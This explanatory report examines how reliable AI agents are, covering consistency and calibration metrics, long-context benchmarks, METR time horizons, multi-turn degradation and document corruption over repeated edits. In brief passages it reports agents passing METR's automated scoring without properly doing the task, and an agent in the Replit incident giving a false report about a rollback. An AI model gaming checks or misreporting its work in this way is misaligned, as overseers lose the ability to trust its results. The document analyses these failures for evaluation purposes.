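Consistency isn't always desirable. A company that uses an agent to suggest advertising slogans doesn't want the same five every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users should reweight or drop metrics to suit their work. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a website for open reviews of research, criticized the lack of guidance on how to do this. It proposed a simple guide based on whether actions are reversible, whether a person oversees the agent and how much is at stake. The review also raised the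 possibility that some metrics overlap, in which case the total would count the same quality twice.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the total because an average can hide a rare disaster. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard limit. But leaving it out means that Claude 3 Haiku's overall score of 0.70 doesn't reflect the fact that it broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks. The safety score is itself an average, so an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically in the other 1% scores 0.99. Anyone setting a hard limit would do better to look at the individual violations. Even then, 130 runs on τ-bench are far too few to show that severe failures are rare.

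The severity grades are also open to question. GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposing personal data. But the metric counts those scores as medium severity and gives them half weight. The PREreview objection is more fundamental, because an AI judge of harm must itself be reliable, and nobody has fully measured how reliable this one is.

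### Would enough capability make reliability scores redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving capability is enough to make agents reliable only if the agents reach perfect accuracy, which current ones don't on realistic work. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and it can state total confidence without ever being wrong. Below perfect accuracy, agents with equal accuracy can still differ in reliability, as A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues expect perfect accuracy to stay out of reach because researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones.

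For outcome consistency, the objection is stronger than this reply implies, because the minimum possible score, (2a − 1)², rises well before accuracy is perfect. The objection is much weaker for safety and robustness. An agent can break the rules and still produce the correct final database, and a high score on the original wording doesn't guarantee a high score on a different wording.

Confidence is easier to test, because some benchmarks are now nearly solved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a result from a published research paper using the paper's code and data. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Princeton framework. They first corrected the benchmark, after finding 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts to the answer. On the corrected 39-task version, one agent scored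 100% and the next four scored 97.4%.

They then ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each in Codex's command-line software. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. Near the top of the scale, the formula leaves little room for any other result, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about smaller models.

The agents were badly underconfident. They succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32.1%, so their calibration score can't have been above about 0.39. On τ-bench, agents were severely overconfident, so a user can't apply one correction to every kind of work.

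Agents' stated confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands had no correlation with failure at the task. Installing old research software often takes several attempts, so an agent could fail a few times and still succeed. The wording of the confidence question may have encouraged agents to treat failed commands as a sign of failure at the task. In the Princeton experiment, agents asked for a confidence figure were told to consider whether they had met errors along the way, and Nadgir and colleagues may have used similar wording.

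Suppose a laboratory accepted results without review only when the agent was at least 80% confident. Because the agent's confidence averaged 32.1%, the laboratory would have to check at least three runs in five, and nearly all of those would be correct. It could correct the average confidence by recording how often the agent succeeds and assuming a 93% chance of success for every run. But that wouldn't help it find the failures, and neither would the agent's own confidence, since no agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing.

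In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex's software but only 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so a company that runs the same model in different software may get quite different reliability scores.

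## How much of the advertised context can a model use?

A system that handles short requests reliably may do worse when the request comes with a 300-page contract. Developers advertise how many tokens fit in a model's context window. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1 million tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the same figure for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A model will accept a text that fits in its window, but it may not find the right clause or notice that two clauses conflict.

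Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. At 500 words a page, a 300-page contract has 150,000 words, or roughly 190,000 to 250,000 tokens, so it would fill at most 25% of a one-million-token window.

A text that fits in a model's advertised context might still not fit in the product the user has. According to the website AI Toolbox, the Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576 tokens, but the Gemini app allows 32,000 without a paid plan, 128,000 on the Plus plan and 1 million only on Pro and Ultra. Android Authority, a technology news site, compared an earlier gap of this kind to an internet provider advertising a fast line without prominently disclosing its slow upload speed.

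A product can also accept a long document without passing all of it to the model. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes a long input (all the material that comes with a task) from a long context (what the model takes in at once). The scaffold can store the contract and let the model read selected parts. The model may then give a wrong answer only because it never read the relevant page.

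### Finding a needle

The usual test of long context is called "needle in a haystack". The tester takes a long text, originally a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle. The model receives the whole text and a question that only the needle answers. The tester repeats this with longer texts and with the needle in different places, and reports how often the model answers correctly.

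Models have had near-perfect scores for years on tests of finding a single "needle" of information in a long text. Google's *Long context*, a developer guide from the time of Gemini 1.5, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100% up to 530,000 tokens and over 99.7% up to a million. But Google also warns that accuracy is lower when the model has to find several needles at once. It says a developer would probably have to send 100 separate requests to find 100 pieces of information with 99% accuracy. Even then, if errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 right is only about 37%.

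The basic test is also easy because the question and the needle usually share words. A harder version, NoLiMa, removes the overlap. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, but the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge like this, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge rather than poor reading of the text. Lawyers often ask questions of this kind, though. To find out whether a supplier can walk away from a deal, they may need a clause headed "Termination for convenience".

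Many tasks also require using far more of the text than one sentence. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) sorts tests by how the work grows with the input. A needle search requires finding one fact, however long the text is. A test called OOLONG requires the model to label nearly every entry and combine the labels, so doubling the input doubles the work. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. GPT-5 handled long inputs on the needle search, but its accuracy started to fall at shorter lengths on OOLONG and at even shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs.

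A model needs only one clause of a 400-clause contract to identify the governing law, but it may need all 400 to summarise the supplier's obligations. Searching for contradictions could involve comparing 79,800 pairs of clauses. A perfect score on a needle-in-a-haystack test is good evidence only that the model can do the first of these tasks.

### Changing only the length

Longer tests are often harder, which makes falling scores difficult to interpret. In GraphWalks, for example, the model gets a list of connections between random codes and has to trace them outwards from a starting point. A longer input means a larger network and more tracing, so a drop in the score could come from the length or from the extra tracing.

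To isolate the effect of length, testers keep the question, the needle (the fact to be found) and the scoring the same and add only irrelevant text. Chroma did this in July 2025 with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. It tested each combination of needle and surrounding text at eight lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. In all the experiments, accuracy fell as the input grew. The better models could answer even loosely worded questions when the text was short, but their accuracy on those questions fell faster as the text got longer.

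Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. For example, the needle gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, while one distractor gave the best tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, whereas GPT models often gave a wrong one confidently. Contracts contain many natural distractors, such as different notice periods for different events, or an old payment term that a later amendment replaced.

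Chroma benefits if customers believe that models handle long inputs badly, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model needn't read everything. But Chroma published its code, and earlier peer-reviewed work also suggests that they do. According to the summary in *Beyond Context Length* (2026), tests with RULER, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, showed that the length most models could use effectively was rarely more than half what their developers claimed.

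Researchers still disagree about whether length itself reduces accuracy. Du and colleagues tested this by masking the added tokens, which prevents the model from using them but keeps the rest of the text in its original position. Accuracy still fell, apparently because of length alone. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduced the effect, then repeated the test with neutral filler left visible. At 32,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 96% to 99% with visible filler and 48% to 54% with masked filler. The paper attributes the loss to the long gaps that masking leaves, which never occur in training, and argues that it shouldn't count as an effect of length.

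Competing text is therefore a more likely cause than length, at least for retrieval. But the experiments used small open models, and visible blank space lowered one model's accuracy at 4,096 tokens.

Irrelevant text may do more harm when a question requires reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred extra tokens could shorten the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model, by 18% on average, and that longer additions cut it by half. In competition mathematics, accuracy fell mostly on problems that were already of medium or high difficulty. A needle test would probably not detect this, because finding a sentence takes little reasoning.

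### What developers report now

OpenAI and Google both use a test called MRCR. The model receives a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, such as asking for poems on one subject, and it has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The common version has eight of these requests, called needles, and each acts as a distractor for the others.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. Each score is the model's best across reasoning settings, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

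Scores at 1 million tokens have risen very quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic published results of 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. All three models accepted the same amount of text, so a buyer comparing context windows would have seen no difference.

MRCR is still a retrieval test. Opper, a service that gives companies access to many models, lists an independent score of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long-context reasoning. That test has different questions and scoring, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much accuracy falls when a model has to reason, but a buyer shouldn't expect 96.3% accuracy on analysis.

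Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for one of Google's cheaper models, reports a context window of up to 1 million tokens and an MRCR score of 97.0%. But that score is an average at the 128,000-token setting, which is about an eighth of the window and much shorter than the contract.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes only one test under "Long context", ProgramBench. An agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks. Anthropic considers the test a strong measure because the runs resemble real work and cover a range of lengths up to the full window. But it doesn't break the score down by length, so a buyer can't tell whether the model did worse on the longest runs. Anthropic's product page for the November model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has no long-context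 row in its benchmark table.

### Do the older findings still hold?

The finding that extra text alone causes large losses seems to hold less well for recent leading models. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) is mainly about agents' stored notes, but it includes a good test of input length. It gave models the same 50 reasoning puzzles and padded the input with other puzzles, without their solutions. When the input grew from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither fall was statistically significant over ten runs.

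*GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over networks of real-world data, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% as the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant. With 100 questions at each length, even an 11-point fall could plausibly be chance, so the results don't rule out a loss that a customer would notice.

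Task difficulty has a clearer effect. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) made its synthetic tasks harder in several ways while keeping them at 128,000 tokens. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did well on the easier versions but did much worse on the harder ones, a decline that length can't explain.

Accuracy also still falls as length increases in many other models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and all of them did worse at 128,000. Most also invented answers more often when asked about things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, that rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

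The evidence on position is mixed. Chroma found that the needle's position made no notable difference. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that two newer open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when the evidence lay near the middle, even with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Agents that choose what to read can also fail by reading too little. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70% of tasks when the environment they had to explore contained 8,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped quickly as the environment grew, and the agents didn't increase their reading in proportion. An agent checking a contract could likewise stop before it reached an amendment that changes the answer.

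### Effective context length

Effective context length is the longest input at which accuracy stays above a stated threshold. It depends on the task and the threshold, so a developer who gives a single figure has to specify both.

GraphWalks results for Claude Mythos 5 show how much they matter. The website Agentpedia took them from Anthropic's system card. On the task of tracing connections outwards, the model scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. On the simpler task of finding which codes lead directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at 1 million. The scores are out of 100 and penalise both missing answers and wrong ones. If the simpler task goes at least as well on shorter inputs, the effective lengths are:

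| Lowest acceptable score | Tracing connections | Finding direct links |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| 90 | At least 256,000, but under 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| 95 | Under 256,000 | 1 million tokens |

The same model can therefore use its whole window or less than about a quarter of it, depending on the task. The tracing task gets harder as the network grows, so these figures don't show the effect of length alone. They may still be useful to a buyer, since a longer contract also has more cross-references to follow.

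Some testers might instead set the threshold relative to the model's accuracy on short inputs, but this can make a weak model look better than it is. If the threshold were 80% of GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at 200,000 tokens, the model's effective length on GraphNIAH would be at least 922,000 tokens, even though it would be getting more than half the answers wrong.

A lawyer with a 300-page contract would need test results for each task she plans, at about 250,000 tokens and on documents with many similar clauses. If she wants every clause on liability, she needs to know what share of them the system finds and how many irrelevant ones it adds. If she asks whether the contract contains a non-compete clause, she needs to know how often the system invents one and how often it misses an existing one. The results should come from repeated runs on the product, plan and reasoning setting she will use.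 They should also cover follow-up questions and redrafting if she plans those, because accuracy can fall over many turns or edits.

She could get some of this by testing the system on an old contract that her firm already knows well. She would ask the same questions twice, once with only the relevant pages and once with the whole document. If the system does well with the relevant pages but badly with the whole document, searching or splitting the contract first may help. If it does badly with both, a larger context window is unlikely to help.

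## How do errors build up over long tasks and conversations?

Revising the lawyer's whole 300-page contract, rather than answering a few questions about it, may take an agent a hundred steps, and a mistake at any of them could spoil the result. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and every one has to be right, its chance of completing the job correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

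If p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of completing the whole job falls to 50% after n steps, where

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Their scores on a benchmark of single steps would differ by less than one point, although the more accurate agent can handle tasks about ten times as long.

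Real agents' errors are not independent, so agents can do better or worse over a long task than that assumption predicts. They can notice and repair mistakes, as the agents on CORE-Bench could when commands failed. If an agent repairs nine of every ten mistakes, a 1% error rate does only as much damage as a 0.1% rate would without repairs.

Agents can also build on a mistake. In τ-bench, a customer named Mia Li calls 21 hours after booking her ticket, which is recent enough for the agent to be allowed to cancel it. If the agent miscalculates this as 27 hours, it will refuse, and everything it tells her afterwards will be consistent with the wrong number. No tool will return an error message that prompts the agent to check its calculation.

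### Does one mistake make the next more likely?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out simple instructions. The researchers judged each addition on its own, so an earlier error in the total didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

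Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The model made more new errors when the record contained more of them. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this effect is probably weaker than it was. Reasoning helps less when the mistake is in a file or database, because there may be no sign of it when the model uses that data later.

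### How long a task can an agent complete?

The usual measure of performance on long work is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. It comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled people to attempt most of them. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

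chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (T/H)^β)

where T is the human time for the task, H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in METR's tests know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. The task also has to be a connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

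According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 1.5 hours. METR thought the companies' unreleased models could probably reach the same success rates on tasks of 16 hours or more and 3 to 4 hours, respectively. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

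The figures for long tasks are very uncertain. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is partly why the November update added longer ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January release of the task set.

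Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In these runs, the agent had passed the automated scoring without properly doing the task.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

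### Does a constant failure rate fit the data?

If an agent fails at a constant rate, as in the formula R(t) = e^(−λt), one horizon is enough to calculate all the others. For a success rate q,

horizon at q = (50% horizon) × ln(1/q) ÷ ln 2.

An agent that completes half of its 10-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks that take 3.2 hours, 90% of those that take 1.5 hours, and 99% of those that take about 9 minutes.

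The measured gaps are wider still. The figures for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that relays METR's results.

| | 50% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Best public models, early 2026 | About 12 hours | About 1.5 hours | 3.9 hours |

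The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed at a constant rate, its chance of success on each task would have been between about 40% and 63%, and six successes or six failures in a row would have been rare. At this length, GPT-5 was closer to the airline's agent A, with its fixed set of failures, than to agent B. Someone who wants to give an agent the same two-hour job every week can therefore learn a lot by testing the agent on that job several times first.

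The time a task takes a human is also a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. If systems instead failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 30-minute task would offer ten times as many chances to fail as a three-minute one.

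Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons could also come from METR's method. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) explains that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because those successes flatten the whole curve.

A 99% success rate is closer to what a company needs before it stops checking a model's work, and the choice of curve matters even more at that level. For a model with horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, the type of curve METR uses gives a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds, while a constant failure rate gives about 10 minutes. Neither estimate is very reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

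Real work may also be much harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. For September 2026, he extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

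Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own 80% figure in May was only 1.5 hours. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked part of it. Horizons on ordinary office work are therefore probably shorter than the published ones, though it isn't clear by how much.

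### The reliability decay curve

METR combines all its tasks into one curve, so its horizons don't show whether length lowers performance more on some kinds of work than on others. To measure this, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing for *Beyond pass@1*. A quarter of the tasks would take a person up to 5 minutes, a quarter 5 to 30 minutes, a quarter 30 minutes to two hours, and a quarter more than two hours. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

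The reliability decay curve plots pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, against task length. A flat curve means the agent is as dependable on long tasks as on short ones. Most of the published results use pass@1 instead, so they show how average success changes with task length but not how consistently agents succeed across repeated attempts. In the standard scaffold, the average score across models fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% as tasks got longer, and was 52.1% on the longest.

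DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 still completed about 80% or more of the longest tasks. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but dropped to 66.7% on the longest, so a buyer who tested only short tasks could have chosen the wrong model for long ones.

Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for completed parts of a task. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The number of steps may explain much of this difference. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. A company that wants to predict how errors will build up would do better to count the agent's steps than the hours its staff would need.

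Their claim that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent is much weaker. They treat a long task as four short ones in a row, so a model that completes 75.8% of short tasks should complete 0.758^4, or about 33%, of long ones. Qwen3 30B completed only 22.2%, which they take as evidence that errors lead to more errors. But eight of the ten models completed more long tasks than this calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% rather than the predicted 74%. They also assume the factor of four, although a task of 30 minutes to two hours is at least six times as long as a five-minute one.

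Their other evidence is that runs on longer tasks more often ended before the agent had finished the first part. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. These early failures could equally mean that the first part of a long task is harder. Limits on steps and tokens may also have cut some long runs short.

### Requests spread over a conversation

People seldom put everything they want into one message. They may ask for a sales report, then say it should cover only Europe, and later add that they want last year's figures. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how much this affects models' answers. They took complete requests, such as to write code, query a database or solve a mathematics problem, and split each into small pieces of information. A simulated user then revealed one piece per turn.

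Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the request was split over several turns than when the model got it all at once. The models did nearly as well as with the original wording when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns, rather than from any meaning lost in splitting the request.

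The models' best results fell only a little, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep it even when later messages contradicted it. The researchers advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong and to include in the first message everything they have learned so far.

The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may be better at waiting or asking questions. The simulated user also never pointed out a mistake, as a real one might. Agents have a similar problem with long histories, though. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes research on web agents that completed 40% to 50% of tasks on their own but fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long series of earlier interactions, even though the necessary information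 was still in their context windows.

### Twenty edits to the same document

In a conversation, a model can at least look back at what the user asked for. When someone repeatedly hands over a document for editing, the model may see only the latest version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, to test what happens to the document's content.

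Checking a complicated edit normally requires an expert or an answer key. Laban and colleagues avoid both by pairing every edit with an instruction that reverses it. In an accounting task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. Each pair of edits is a round trip, and its output becomes the input of the next. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, a program compares the document with the original.

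Every interaction is a new session, so the model has no memory of its earlier work. Errors can build up only through the document.

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation, subtitles and recipes. The documents are real, come from the internet and are mostly a few pages long. The model also receives related files that it doesn't need. Laban and colleagues wrote a scoring program for each field. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

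All 19 models damaged the documents, and their scores fell by half on average. The decline differed between models, as the selection shows. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
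| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20, so a buyer would have learned little from a short test about which one to use for long work.

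Critical failures account for about 80% of the damage, so a typical document doesn't decline slowly and steadily as the averages suggest. In most round trips the strong models preserve nearly everything, and then one edit goes badly wrong. Some documents suffered heavy damage early while others came through almost intact, which also explains why the averages fall more slowly than simple compounding predicts. If GPT-5.4 had lost 5.7% of what remained on every round trip, its score would have finished at 56, not 71.5.

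Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the leading ones more often kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot. An accountant could find a missing payment by counting the entries in a ledger, for example, but would need to compare the totals to find an altered amount.

Longer documents lowered scores more when the task was also longer. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. With documents of 10,000 tokens, its final score was 59.9. In a separate test with 100 interactions, its score ended below 60 and was still falling, though more slowly. Leaving out the unneeded files raised its score after 20 interactions from 71.5 to 77.8.

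Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a simple scaffold that let them read and write files and run code, which in principle allows a model to change one line without rewriting the whole document. All four did worse with these tools, by six points on average, although GPT-5.4 lost only three. The models still mostly rewrote files by writing out the text themselves, and the tool calls gave them much more text to read.

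Results depended heavily on the field. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python programming was the only field in which most models met that standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes.

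The media attention led Microsoft, where the three researchers work, to publish a clarification titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, and under 1% on average for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure whether a model completed the task or satisfied the user. It also says that products in real use can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight.

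Microsoft sells AI assistants for office work, so it has an interest in this reading, but the objections are fair. Few people split a ledger and merge it again ten times without checking it. A round trip also can't show which of its two edits caused the damage. A model that left the document untouched would get a perfect score, although Laban and colleagues checked that the models attempted the edits. But they didn't test the safeguards that Microsoft lists, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage those would prevent.

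Newer models probably do better. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the test, and the score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in that time. A company using GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 shouldn't assume a loss of 25%. It can measure the loss itself by running the benchmark, which Laban and colleagues have published.

### Finding where a run went wrong

A final score can't show which of a hundred steps caused a failure. To find out, somebody has to read the trace, the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did. They try to reconstruct the failure sequence, a chain of events in which an early error causes or hides later ones.

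An analyst usually starts from the wrong result and works back to the earliest step that departed from what the task required. In the Mia Li example, the agent makes this first error when it counts 27 hours instead of 21. The analyst then traces which later steps relied on the error, here the refusal to cancel and the advice that followed. Finally, the analyst looks for points where the agent, a tool or a person could have caught the mistake. For example, Mia Li might have mentioned that she had booked the day before, and the agent might have ignored it.

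The earliest error in a failed run may not have caused the failure, because the agent may have repaired it or never relied on it. An analyst can check by restarting the run from just before the error, several times with the error corrected and several times without, because results vary from run to run. If the agent succeeds much more often with the correction, the error contributed to the failure.

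Each part of the sequence suggests a different fix. The airline could prevent the error by having a program calculate the hours since booking. It could stop the error from spreading by having the agent look up the booking time again before refusing a cancellation. In the Replit incident, detection was the weak point, because the agent gave a false report about the rollback.

Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than 60 named types of error from 27 papers on how agents fail and merged them into six groups, including wrong tool calls, poor planning and decline over long tasks. They required any paper that proposed its own categories to report how often the people reading the traces agreed. That rate matters because careful readers can disagree about which step was the first mistake. They describe their grouping as one of several reasonable options.

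Some faults recur in the traces of long runs. Web agents failed more often because they lost sight of the original goal or got stuck in loops than because they couldn't find information. Software agents reread files they had already dealt with, repeated failed commands and wrote unnecessary summaries, all of which added to the text they had to work through. Other agents invented missing details, such as dates, when they should have asked the user.

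Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate some of it. Khanal and colleagues look for what they call a meltdown, when an agent stops making coherent progress. Their program examines the last five tool calls and calculates

H = −(sum over tools of p × ln p)

where p is each tool's share of the calls. Five calls to the same tool give H = 0, and five calls to five different tools give 1.61. The program reports a meltdown when H is high and has risen sharply. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to their more ambitious plans.

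This measure can miss a breakdown in which an agent calls the same tool over and over, because H is then zero and the agent looks perfectly orderly. The researchers handled that case separately by stopping any run in which the agent repeated an identical call three times within six steps. An agent can also have good reasons to switch between many tools, so a high H alone doesn't show that it is lost.

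Khanal and colleagues also tried giving agents a notepad, and the scaffold showed its contents to the model at every step. On long tasks, the notepad made no difference or lowered the partial-credit score for all ten models, even though notes might be expected to help an agent that forgets its goal. Writing notes used up steps, and the agent would have kept seeing a wrong note for the rest of the run.

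## Does the system work as well in people's hands?

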